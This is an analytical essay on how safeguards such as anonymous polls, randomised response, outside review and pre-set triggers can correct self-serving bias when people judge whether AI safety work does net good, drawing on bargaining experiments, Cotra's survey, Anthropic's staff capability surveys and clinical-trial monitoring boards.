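# Institutional safeguards against self-serving judgments of AI safety work's impact

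## What a judgment of net impact is, and how self-interest biases it

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is done at the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who do this work often have to judge whether it does more good than harm, because research that makes a model safer can also make it more useful, easier to sell and quicker to release. Their pay, status and friendships usually give them a reason to conclude that it does more good. Institutional safeguards are rules or arrangements meant to make this judgment more accurate or to expose its bias. They include anonymous polls, outside review, resignation conditions that a person sets in advance, refusal of equity (shares or share options in the employer), protection for staff who speak up, and funding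 that does not come from AI companies.

The net impact of a piece of work is the difference it makes to the world, good minus harm, compared with what would have happened without it. If V stands for the value of how things turn out, then

net impact = V(world with the work) − V(world without the work).

The counterfactual baseline is the world without the work, which nobody observes. Because the future is uncertain, people usually estimate net impact in expectation, averaging over possible outcomes weighted by probability. A project can be net positive in expectation and still turn out badly. The sign of net impact is whether it is positive or negative. People dispute the sign in AI safety, whereas in many charitable fields the doubt is mostly about size, and a poor project wastes money.

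Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, made such a judgment unusually openly in late 2025, when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude. He judged Anthropic net positive in expectation. He argued that an AI company can do some useful things that outsiders cannot easily do, such as studying alarming behaviour in the most advanced models and publishing the results, and that Anthropic seemed unusually likely to do them. He thought this outweighed the company's part in speeding up AI development and intensifying the race between developers. He wrote that he was less sure of this conclusion than he would like to be.

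This judgment depends heavily on the baseline. Carlsmith put the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thought that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with present knowledge. Anthropic looks harmful compared with a world in which nobody builds it, but may look helpful compared with one in which its competitors go ahead regardless. Carlsmith's positive judgment depends on the second comparison. He tried to picture the AI industry with and without Anthropic and felt worse about the industry without it. But he added that this requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which is hard. If the company has drawn too many safety researchers into one place, someone who imagines the industry without the company or its staff will miss that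 harm.

Carlsmith also judged the net impact of his own work separately from the company's. To a first approximation, an employee helps the employer do more of what it is already doing, so whether the company is net positive or negative is a reasonable first guess for the job. But a particular job can have the opposite effect. Carlsmith knew safety researchers at institutions he considered much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative, and he still thought they were right to work there. Anyone who designs a safeguard has to decide whether it is for judgments about the company or judgments about a person's own work there, because the same person can honestly reach different answers to the two.

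### Why events rarely correct the judgment

A doctor who believes in a useless drug can find out by running a trial, but nobody can run a trial on Anthropic, or on a safety team inside it, because there is no second world without them to serve as a control group. The most important effects are also years away, and even once an outcome is known, it will probably have more than one plausible explanation. If very capable AI comes and no disaster follows, safety researchers may have prevented one, the danger may have been smaller than they feared, or they may have hastened the technology and been lucky.

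Capabilities work gets much quicker feedback than safety work. An engineer who claims to have made a model better at programming can test that claim the same afternoon. Safety researchers also run tests, but a good score shows only that a method worked on the model tested. It doesn't show whether the method will lower the risk from later models, or whether its main effect was to help the company sell the current one.

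A person can be wrong for an entire career about whether AI safety work has a positive or negative net impact and never encounter a fact that refutes their view. Plausible arguments exist on both sides, so someone who wants to reach a particular conclusion can easily find a respectable reason for it.

### Whether safety work at AI companies does harm

Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) makes four arguments. ("AGI labs" are AI companies; AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks.) First, Ellen doubts that safety researchers can catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. Second, safety work spills over into capabilities. Techniques for inspecting a model or making it follow instructions help turn it into a product,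 and findings about dangerous abilities may give colleagues ideas for building them. Third, under competition, managers can direct safety researchers to commercial work they never signed up for, and may dismiss those who refuse. Fourth, a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers, a practice known as safety-washing.

Ellen did not estimate how large an effect any of these mechanisms has. The evidence is also uneven. DeepMind's merger with Google Brain and OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft are documented, but Ellen's report that Google managers had moved DeepMind safety researchers onto a product launch was third-hand, as Ellen acknowledged.

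80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that lists jobs at AI companies, disagreed, replying that even a non-safety role at such a company could be the best step for some of its readers. Another reader made the main counterfactual argument, that if a safety-minded person turns the job down, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety will take it. On this view, the safety-washing will still happen, only slightly less effectively, and the company will have lost someone who might have shifted its shared beliefs.

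This reply has force for one person deciding alone, provided that the company would fill the post anyway. But the same reader accepted that it would also justify taking jobs in capabilities research, and staff at every competing company can use it about the others. Ellen argued that if a whole community stopped recommending these jobs and said publicly why, it would withdraw an endorsement that the companies benefit from and might begin to restrict their work. The two sides are therefore partly discussing different choices, since one applicant's refusal would change little but a collective refusal might change a good deal. Whether a collective refusal is realistic is an empirical question that neither side has settled.

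In a related dispute, critics suspect that AI companies support safety work only while it requires little sacrifice, and drop it when it would delay a release. A defender can accept most of this and still think the work worthwhile, because a company that is unwilling to delay releases may readily give safety researchers 5% of its computing power, which is a very large amount for them. A critic will say the company gives up the same 5% to get good publicity. Both descriptions fit the facts, and an employee of the company has an obvious reason to prefer the defender's.

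### Four sources of error

Money is the easiest form of self-interest to see. A researcher who concludes that the work is harmful may have to give up a salary and usually equity, which is a large part of total pay at AI companies. Carlsmith, who decided to accept equity for now, pointed out that a cash salary can have a similar effect, since people who want to keep it may avoid making trouble.

Concern for status and career can bias a judgment of impact even when no money is involved. Someone who has spent ten years becoming known for a line of research would lose some of that standing by concluding that the research does harm. Researchers also gain reputation when influential people think their work looks valuable, and nobody can check directly whether the work lowered the risk of a catastrophe.

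Colleagues' views are harder to classify as a bias, because it is often sensible to give weight to what clever and well-informed people think. But colleagues have mostly read the same documents and talked to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. In an online discussion of Carlsmith's move, an Anthropic employee who holds equity said that its value contributed only a tiny part of the pressure on their judgment. The employee also listed social surroundings, a secure high-status job and reluctance to hurt people's feelings as biases. The employee may be right about the equity, but another commenter had already objected that people do not notice everything that influences them, so not feeling influenced by the money is weak evidence that it had no influence.

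Selection effects make staff opinion unrepresentative without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 researchers consider working for a company, and 60 of them think the work is harmful. If only the other 40 join, a survey of staff will find complete agreement that the work is good, even though nobody has been dishonest or swayed by pay. Resignations later have the same effect, because employees who come to see the work as harmful leave. Replacing the 40 employees' equity with cash would not correct for the missing 60, but a survey that included people who had declined offers or resigned might.

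### The experiments on self-serving bias

The first three of these errors are forms of self-serving bias, the tendency to reach, often without noticing, the conclusion that suits one's own interests. This bias is hard to measure at an AI company because people choose where they work and nobody knows the right answer. In the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several co-authors, designed an experiment, based on a lawsuit, that avoids both problems.

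In one experiment, each pair of participants received the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. The experimenters randomly assigned one participant to play the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both knew that they had the same material. Each privately estimated how much a judge had awarded after reading the same testimony, and what a fair settlement would be. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in pretend legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied. Because the roles were assigned randomly, any systematic gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' estimates must come from the role.

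Across this series of experiments, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as high, on average, as defendants did. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) reports that in the 1995 version, the experimenters paid a $1 bonus for a prediction within $5,000 of the truth. The bonus was small, but participants had nothing to gain by stating a private guess they did not believe, so most of them seem to have believed their mistaken predictions.

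The 1995 experiment also varied when participants learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file, while others learned it just before the negotiation, after they had read the file and made their estimates. In the late-role group, the bias disappeared and more pairs settled. The researchers had expected this because they reasoned that reading evidence in a slanted way is easier than revising a fair estimate one has already made. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of the whole series, likewise traced the bias to selective evaluation of information. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, ran a laboratory replication of the 1995 study.

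Explaining the bias to people who already know which side they are on does not reduce it. Participants who received an explanation were as biased as the other participants and settled no more often. They expected the other side to show the bias but thought they were immune to it.

A more demanding instruction worked when Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran the lawsuit with 49 pairs of MBA students whose results counted towards their course grades. In 23 pairs, both students read a short warning that disputants often overlook the weak points of their own case, and then had to list those weak points. The other 26 pairs negotiated as usual. Nine of the usual pairs (35%) failed to settle, compared with one of the pairs that made lists (4%). The average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's predictions was $21,783 without the lists and $4,676 with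 them. Legal costs were about half as high with the lists.

The sample was small, and the standard error on the $4,676 was $6,091, so the remaining gap might be zero or as much as about $16,000. Still, the result agrees with other research that Babcock and colleagues cite, in which people who had to give reasons against their own view became less overconfident and less prone to hindsight bias.

Autor cautions that these results may not hold outside the experiments, because the participants were inexperienced, the stakes were low, and participants may have behaved as they thought the experimenters wanted. There is some evidence that experienced negotiators show the bias too. Negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania showed it in their choice of which other districts to compare themselves with, though this was a survey and some of their answers may have been tactical.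 The bias also doesn't depend on money. In a 1954 study, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football game between their teams, and each side's supporters counted fewer fouls by their own team than the opposing supporters did.

The bias is probably worse for an AI safety researcher than for these students. The researcher may hold the role for years, while the students held theirs for about an hour. A judge had also ruled in the students' case, but no one will rule on whether a safety team does more good than harm. Babcock and colleagues suspected that even real litigants would need many disappointing verdicts before they blamed their own judgment instead of unfair judges. None of this tells us how large the bias is at an AI company, but it is a reason to distrust the assurance "I know about the bias, so I allow for it" and to value opinions that a person wrote down before taking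 the job. Carlsmith considered himself lucky to have published many of his core views on AI before he joined Anthropic. The written list of weaknesses is also very easy to copy, but neither the opponent nor the judge ever saw the students' lists, and staff who have to hand theirs to a manager may write something more guarded.

### How much an insider's statement should count

An outsider who hears an employee call the work "net positive" needs some way of deciding how far to believe it. The evidential weight of a statement is the chance of hearing it if it is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if it is false. To use it, the listener turns a prior probability into odds and multiplies:

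odds after the statement = odds before × evidential weight.

Suppose, hypothetically, that insiders say "net positive" 95% of the time when the work is net positive and 80% of the time when it is not. The evidential weight of their statement is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. A listener who initially gave the work a 50% chance of being net positive, which is odds of 1 to 1, should rise only to 54% after hearing it. If a safeguard cuts the 80% to 40% without changing the 95%, the weight becomes 2.38, and the same statement should raise the listener from 50% to 70%.

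If insiders who do not say "net positive" say "net negative" instead, the same assumptions give the value of that statement too.

| Illustrative case | Chance of hearing it if the work is net positive | Chance if it is net negative | Evidential weight for "net positive" | A 50% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Net positive", no safeguard | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| "Net positive", with safeguard | 95% | 40% | 2.38 | 70% |
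| "Net negative", no safeguard | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| "Net negative", with safeguard | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 8% |

Without a safeguard, an insider who says the work does harm should lower a listener's confidence that it does good from 50% to 20%, because people rarely speak against their own interest by accident. An insider who defends the work should barely change that confidence.

How informative a "net positive" judgment is depends only on the ratio of the two figures. If a safeguard made staff more pessimistic about everything, and so halved the figures from 95% and 80% to 47.5% and 40%, a "net positive" would be as uninformative as before. A safeguard should therefore be judged by whether criticism comes more often when the work is harmful, rather than by how much criticism it produces.

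Asking more insiders may add little evidence. If ten insiders all said "net positive" and their errors were independent, the combined weight would be 1.19 to the tenth power, or roughly 5.6, and the listener could go from 50% to about 85%. But ten colleagues share an employer, a pay scheme and a social circle, and the same hiring process selected them all. In the worst case, their ten statements provide no more evidence than one.

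### What a safeguard can do about it

A safeguard can remove a financial interest. An employee who takes cash instead of equity has less to lose from a negative conclusion about the work's impact, as does a nonprofit that finds donors outside the AI companies. These changes don't remove the interest in protecting one's reputation and friendships.

Anonymous polls and legal protection for staff can reveal the views of people who already think the work is harmful but keep quiet about it. They do much less to correct sincere error. As far as anyone can tell, the students in the lawsuit experiment reported their honest estimates, so an anonymous poll of the plaintiffs would have produced the same inflated figure.

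One safeguard is to bring in another judge. This could be a reviewer from outside the field or an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. A new judge avoids the insider's bias only to the extent that they don't share it, and reviewers also have fees, careers and friendships that can bias them.

A researcher can also commit in advance to later action by naming a trigger, an observable event that will oblige them to resign or stop a project. They name it before the event happens, when they don't yet have a reason to explain it away. The lawsuit experiment offers some indirect support for this, since participants who did not yet know which side they would be on judged the evidence fairly. The comparison is imperfect because a researcher who sets a trigger after joining a company already knows which side they are on.

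## Anonymous polls of the people doing the work

An employee who thinks a safety project does harm may keep quiet because a manager, funder or friend would find out. An anonymous poll lets people give that opinion without attaching their name. Whoever sets one up has to decide exactly what to ask, whom to ask, who will run it, how to keep the answers anonymous, what action a given result will require and what to publish. Ajeya Cotra published enough about a survey she ran in 2023, which was not anonymous, to show the effect of most of these choices.

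### Cotra's survey and the unilateralist's curse

Cotra, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, planned a call for research proposals, which she later split into two, on measuring what large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can do in practice. She expected the research to speed up AI development somewhat, since it might reveal commercial uses that attract investment or help developers improve training methods. But she thought the benefits were larger. Good measurements could convince people that very powerful AI was close, if it was, and would make it possible to require stronger precautions once models reached a certain level of ability.

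She ran the survey to check whether going ahead would be a case of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this name to a problem that arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody. Each person estimates the action's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the whole group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly wrong.

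In their model, V* is the true value of the action, and each of N people sees V* plus a random error with cumulative distribution function F. If the action is harmful, so that V* is below zero, the chance that a given person mistakes it for a good one is

p = 1 − F(−V*),

and the chance that at least one of the N people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the true value is −1. One person gets the sign wrong 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. Everyone in the model wants the common good and no one's estimate is biased, so the curse is a different problem from self-serving bias.

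Bostrom and colleagues discuss several remedies. People can pool their information, or each can require a margin of safety before acting. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. They can also agree to follow a majority vote. With five voters and the numbers above, the vote goes wrong only if at least three make the same mistake, which happens about 3% of the time.

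*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. They replied that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that the curse can be real even where other pressures make people too conformist. A majority vote looks sensible for a funder deciding whether to start something risky, but it is a poor test for an employee deciding whether to expose a problem, because most colleagues will usually oppose disclosure.

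Cotra emailed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. Of the 30 who replied, 25 thought the call would be positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea.

The 17 people who did not reply might have been more hostile than the 30 who did. The simplest check is to assume that all 17 were negative. The count would then be 25 in favour and 18 against, and 25 is still 53% of the 47 people she asked, so there cannot have been a majority against the project. Few polls could pass this test, because it requires more than half of everyone invited to reply and approve, which is impossible if only half reply.

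The calculation assumes that the 30 people who replied meant what they said. In the worst case, four insincere supporters would be enough to turn a 25 to 18 majority in favor into a majority against. Counting only the people who replied, it would take 13.

### The exact question

Cotra asked whether the call for proposals would be positive or negative, all things considered, and told people to ignore opportunity cost (whatever else she could do with her time). A positive answer therefore doesn't show that the project is the best use of Cotra's time. One respondent who answered "positive" also put the chance that she had something better to do at about 50%.

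She asked separately for respondents' first instinct, before they had thought deeply or deferred to others. Only 16 of the 30 liked the idea instinctively, and 11 felt torn. She also asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how far they had a view of their own, and 25 chose 4 or 5. This is only weak evidence that their answers were independent, since people often misjudge what has influenced them.

Some of the most useful information was in the written comments. One respondent leaned positive but wrote that it depended on what the money paid for, a condition the multiple-choice answers didn't capture. A $5 million training run that taught advanced models to play a wide range of games seemed bad to this person, but projects below about $1 million were probably good.

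Staff who answer "Is our work net positive?" may have the company, their team or their own job in mind, and each may use a different baseline. A better question would name the work and the baseline, such as "Compared with a world in which this team did not exist and its members worked elsewhere, has the team made an AI catastrophe more or less likely?" Asking for the probability that the work is harmful would also help, because someone who says 2% and someone who says 45% would both tick "net positive", although only the second is close to changing their mind.

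Net positive is also a low standard. In an online discussion of Anthropic's impact, one commenter said that a company could be net positive and still waste most of its opportunity to do good. Adding the question "What one change would most improve the effect of this work?" to a poll lets critics suggest improvements even if they do not think the work should stop.

### Who is asked

Bostrom and colleagues noticed a problem with letting only the people who can take an action vote on it. Some people may be unable to take it because they once decided it was a bad idea and so never acquired the skills or equipment. Excluding them biases the vote towards those who like the idea. A poll of current staff is biased in the same way.

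Suppose 100 people join a safety team. After a few years, 30 of them have come to think the work is harmful, and 20 of those 30 leave. A poll of the remaining 80 finds 10 critics, or 12.5%, although 30% of those who joined came to that view. If the company then hires 20 enthusiastic replacements, the share falls to 10%. Criticism has dropped from 30% before the departures to 10% after the hiring without anyone changing their mind, but someone comparing polls from those two times might conclude that the company had won its staff over.

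Polling former staff as well corrects this only to the extent that they reply. If 10 of the 20 leavers reply, the pollster finds 20 critics among 90 people, or 22%. Leavers are easiest to reach in the week they leave, so an employer could offer them the poll then and have an outside organisation keep the answers. People who turned down a job offer are harder to find, but the recruiting department has their addresses.

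Cotra avoided this problem by drawing her list from across the field. She tried to represent academics, people at AI companies, policy specialists and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI. She acknowledged that the median answer would depend on whom she included, asked respondents to name people or schools of thought she had missed, and got no suggestions. Still, everyone on the list had made a career of reducing AI risk, so the list was unlikely to include anyone who had left the field because they thought its work did harm.

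Current staff may also lack the knowledge to answer. In the discussion of Anthropic's impact, a former employee who was asked about the company's policy work replied that policy was not their field and that they were not confident in their understanding of it. Another commenter had heard from people at policy organisations that this work was mostly unhelpful, and complained that Anthropic's staff kept trusting their policy team. The complaint is hearsay, but if lobbying is a large part of a company's effect on the world, a poll of its engineers may mostly measure how much they trust colleagues in another department. A pollster could ask respondents which parts of the company's work they know first-hand and report those answers separately.

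### Who runs the poll

One reader objected that an independent party should have designed and run Cotra's survey. She had a lot of influence over funding in the field, she seemed to have chosen the respondents herself, and she began her request by saying that she wanted to launch the project. The survey was also not anonymous. The reader took no position on whether the project was a good idea.

This objection is serious because people who might one day need a grant had to tell a grant-maker, under their own names, whether her plan was harmful. Her email also gave her own conclusion before asking for theirs. To her credit, she published the email and disclosed that her husband ran the parent organisation of one possible applicant, which she excluded. But disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to be agreeable, and nobody knows how many of the 25 favourable answers were a little warmer than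 the respondent's real opinion.

Companies have polled their own staff on related questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the new model's abilities and risks, describes one such poll. The poll was about what the model could do, not whether Anthropic's work does good, but one answer was again more convenient for the employer. Anthropic's safety policy included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and crossing it would oblige the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the resulting risks. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 technical staff.

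The survey asked whether, within three months and with better supporting software, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely", because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The summary of results says 0 of 16 participants believed the model could do it.

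METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One of the five people never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so the accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one unclear. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk, and that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR had seen only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

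The wording had faults too. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as people who put it at 49%. The table with the key question had a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which might have nudged people towards a low answer. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either a "below 1%" option or a free choice of percentage. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly for other reasons, including months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

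Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. This time the company did not follow up with them, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. Five people initially gave an inconvenient answer in each survey, but Anthropic's summaries reported none of those answers from the first survey and all of them from the second, because the company followed up only in the first. Asking people to clarify their answers is reasonable when a question is confusing, but the pollster should then also contact some of the people who gave the convenient answer, since they may have misread the question too.

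Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure in the 16-person survey. Anthropic could at least have asked more people, since it has surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they use Claude at work.

### Keeping the answers anonymous

When a company runs an anonymous poll on its own computers, critics have to trust the people they are criticising to protect their anonymity. An outside group can run the poll instead. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for protection of AI employees, has opened a survey to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their employers handle concerns and which channels they use. It does not cover net impact, but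 a poll on that subject could be run the same way.

AIWI promises not to track IP addresses or use cookies, and it stores any contact details separately from the answers. Every question is optional, even the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI asks people on a work computer to switch to a personal device and a private network. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the survey.

An anonymous survey on the open internet has to keep out impostors, and doing so can weaken the anonymity. AIWI recruits through channels where it has some idea who people are, asks small questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looks for contradictory responses. It also says that it monitors metadata on how people move through the survey, although the same page promises that it collects none. It may mean two different kinds of data, but an employee worried about being identified cannot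 tell. Because anyone eligible can take part, there is also no fixed list of invitees on which to base the worst-case calculation that worked for Cotra's survey. AIWI has said it will publish a report, but no results appear to be out as of early October 2026.

Technical protection also fails in small groups. If a team has four members and the published results show that all four think the work is harmful, their manager knows what each of them said. A pollster can reduce this risk by combining the results of small teams before publishing and by leaving out details such as seniority and start date, which together may identify one person.

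Some people will not trust any pollster. Randomised response gives them some protection even if the pollster secretly records who said what. The pollster asks each person whether they think the work does more harm than good, and the person flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they say "yes". If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" is the person's opinion or the result of the coin flip.

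The pollster can still estimate the total. Heads should produce a "yes" from half the group, and tails should reveal the opinion of the other half:

share who say "yes" = ½ + ½ × share who think the work harmful.

If 58 of 100 people say "yes", the estimate is 2 × 0.58 − 1, or 16%. But the coins add a lot of noise. The standard error is 2 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100), or about 0.099, which gives a 95% margin of about 19 points. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to 35%. If 100 people answered directly and 16 said "yes", the margin would be about 7 points, and matching that with coins would take more than 700 people. With the 16 respondents in Anthropic's survey, the margin would be about 48 points, which is too wide to be useful.

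The protection is also incomplete. Critics always say "yes" and other people say it half the time, so critics are twice as likely to say it. A manager who knew the 16% estimate and saw one employee's "yes" should raise the chance that this employee is a critic from 16% to 28%. A "no" shows that the employee isn't a critic, which tempts cautious people to say "no" even when the coin lands heads. If five people do that, the count falls from 58 to 53 and the estimate from 16% to 6%.

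### What result triggers what action

Cotra told her respondents that she wanted to learn whether a majority of informed people would want to stop the project, but she did not promise to cancel it if they did. She counted the four people who had no idea among those who would not vote to stop it, for a total of 29 out of 30. That is fair for a test of majority opposition, but 25 out of 30 is the better figure for anyone who thinks a risky project needs positive support.

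Anthropic set no threshold in advance for the Opus 4.6 survey. It said only that a model above the line would probably get many yes answers across most parts of the company. Without a fixed number, the people reading the results can decide whether five out of 16 counts as "many" when they already know which conclusion they prefer.

A firmer rule might require the board to commission an outside review, and publish it within three months, if at least 20% of current and former staff think a project does net harm. The organisation should announce the rule before anyone votes. A review is a better first step than cancellation, because the 20% may be wrong and because drastic consequences give managers a strong motive to influence the vote. Staff can also attach their own consequence, such as a pledge to stop work if enough colleagues make the same pledge.

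The threshold has to suit the polling method. If the true share of critics is 10% and the organisation uses the coin method with 100 people, the estimate will reach 20% about one time in six. A direct poll would cause far fewer false alarms if staff trusted it enough to answer honestly.

### What to publish

An outsider can judge a poll only if the organisers publish the exact wording, how they chose whom to invite, how many people they invited and how many replied. If they contacted anyone afterwards, they should publish the original answers beside the revised ones. It helps to commit to these disclosures before the poll opens, since an organisation that chooses what to publish later can more easily favour good news.

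Selective publication can happen without anyone intending it. Cotra let each respondent decide what she could share. Seventeen of the 30 allowed her to say that they had taken part, and eight allowed her to publish their answers under their names. Seven of those eight were positive or leaned positive, and one had no idea. Someone who read only the named answers would have missed the one person who leaned negative. Cotra also published the full totals, which include that person.

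Anonymity also makes poll answers harder for readers to judge. When 80,000 Hours defended its advice on jobs at AI companies, it cited its published collection of anonymous expert opinions on the benefits and harms of working on AI capabilities. In the discussion under *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen questioned whether to trust such advice when it comes from researchers whom technology companies pay or fund. Readers of anonymous opinions cannot tell which experts have that financial interest. They also cannot tell how common each opinion is unless the publisher counts them. A pollster can solve much of this by reporting answers by group, for example staff with equity, staff without it, former staff and people who have never worked for an AI company, as long as each group is large enough to keep its members anonymous.

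### Fear of speaking and sincere bias

Anonymity lets staff voice criticism they would otherwise be afraid to give, and an organisation can roughly estimate how much they hold back. It could ask half its staff, chosen at random, to answer under their names and the other half to answer anonymously. If 5% of the first group and 16% of the second say the work is harmful, then about 11% of staff would probably hide that view when named, allowing for sampling error. A large gap would suggest that staff need better legal protection when they speak openly.

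Anonymity does not correct a bias that people sincerely share. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, a majority of five voters approves a harmful project with a true value of −1 only about 3% of the time. But if the voters all work for the same company and a shared bias adds 1.5 to each one's estimate, each has a 69% chance of approving the project. Polling more people then makes the wrong answer more likely, even if every ballot is secret and honest. A majority of five approves the project 83% of the time, and a majority of 47 does so more than 99% of the time.

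A pollster could look for this bias by borrowing the written list of weaknesses from the lawsuit experiments. A random half of the staff would anonymously write down the best arguments that their work does harm before voting, and the other half would simply vote. If the first half were clearly more critical, that would suggest that the usual answer depends partly on not considering those arguments. If the two halves agreed, the bias might be small, or too strong for a short exercise to shift.

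## Outside review of whether a safety project does good

When the people working on a project sincerely share a bias, polling more of them doesn't correct it. An outside review lets people who don't work on the project, and don't need a particular answer, judge whether it does good. Published reviews of AI safety organisations have mostly assessed whether a project is well run or good value for money, and have seldom tested whether it does net harm. Medical researchers have much more practice at looking for harm in something experts believe is helpful.

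### Data monitoring boards

In a large clinical trial, investigators assign patients at random to a treatment or a placebo, and usually neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. While the trial is running, a data monitoring board checks whether the treatment is killing people. Its members are doctors and statisticians who don't run the trial and have no financial stake in the treatment. A separate statistician sends them the results for each group, which the investigators don't see. The board meets at set times and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The trial's sponsor usually pays the members, but the fee is the same whatever they recommend.

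The board follows a stopping rule, which specifies in advance how large a difference between the groups would justify ending the trial early. The rule has to allow for repeated looks at the data. If a board applied the usual 5% significance test at five evenly spaced meetings, a treatment with no effect would have about a 14% chance of appearing helpful or harmful at least once. Statisticians therefore require stronger evidence early on. Under a common rule by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, the difference must exceed about 4.6 standard errors at the first of five meetings, but only about 2.0 at the last. Many boards accept weaker evidence for harm than for benefit, because patients shouldn't have to keep taking a drug until it is certain to be harmful.

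The best-known success of such a board is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them because they believed the drugs saved lives. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and then randomised only those whose extra beats had become much rarer, so by the measure doctors were using, the drugs had already worked on everyone in the trial.

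In April 1989 the board recommended stopping two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. The investigators published the numbers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that August. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), or roughly one extra death for every 22 people treated. The investigators had designed the trial to detect a benefit, and the board had added a boundary for harm before it looked at any results.

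A doctor in ordinary practice could hardly have noticed the extra deaths. With 20 such patients on the drugs, all of whom had already had a heart attack, the doctor would expect 1.5 deaths in ten months instead of 0.6, and would see the patients' heart traces improve. The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the study because its results were still unclear. A follow-up trial of moricizine ended in 1991, after 17 of the 665 patients taking it had died in the first two weeks of treatment, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not take it.

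### How far the comparison holds

The board could reach a verdict less than two years after the trial began because the drugs were assigned at random, deaths are easy to count, and more than 1,400 patients took part. Safety projects mostly lack all three advantages.

Some smaller questions do allow randomisation. A training programme with more good applicants than places could draw lots among those near the cut-off and, three years later, compare the careers of those who got places with those who didn't. With 50 people in each group, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be chance. Even a clear result would show only where people ended up working, and someone would still have to judge whether their working there makes the world safer.

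The trial also shows the danger of relying on surrogate outcomes, which are easily measured results that stand in for the one people care about. Extra heartbeats were a surrogate for death, and a reviewer who looked only at them would have approved encainide. Papers published, researchers trained and scores on safety tests are surrogates for a lower risk of catastrophe, and their link to that risk is much less well established than the link the cardiologists wrongly relied on.

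A safety project can copy the board's procedure even without randomised data, though its stopping rule will be cruder and its reviewers will make more mistakes. The board's members had nothing to gain from either outcome. They decided what would count as harm when few people expected any, and they saw the results before the investigators could offer explanations for them.

### Setting up a review

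The team should begin by writing down, step by step, how the project is supposed to do good. Suppose the team has to find a method that works, persuade a company to adopt it, do both before anyone else would have, and have the method still work on later, more capable models. If each step has a 60% chance given the ones before, the whole path has a 13% chance. The path to harm may be shorter. If the method also makes models more useful, it may speed up AI progress as soon as it works and a company adopts it. Those two steps, at 60% each, have a 36% chance of both happening. With these made-up numbers, the project is net positive only if the benefit would be at least 2.8 times as large as the harm.

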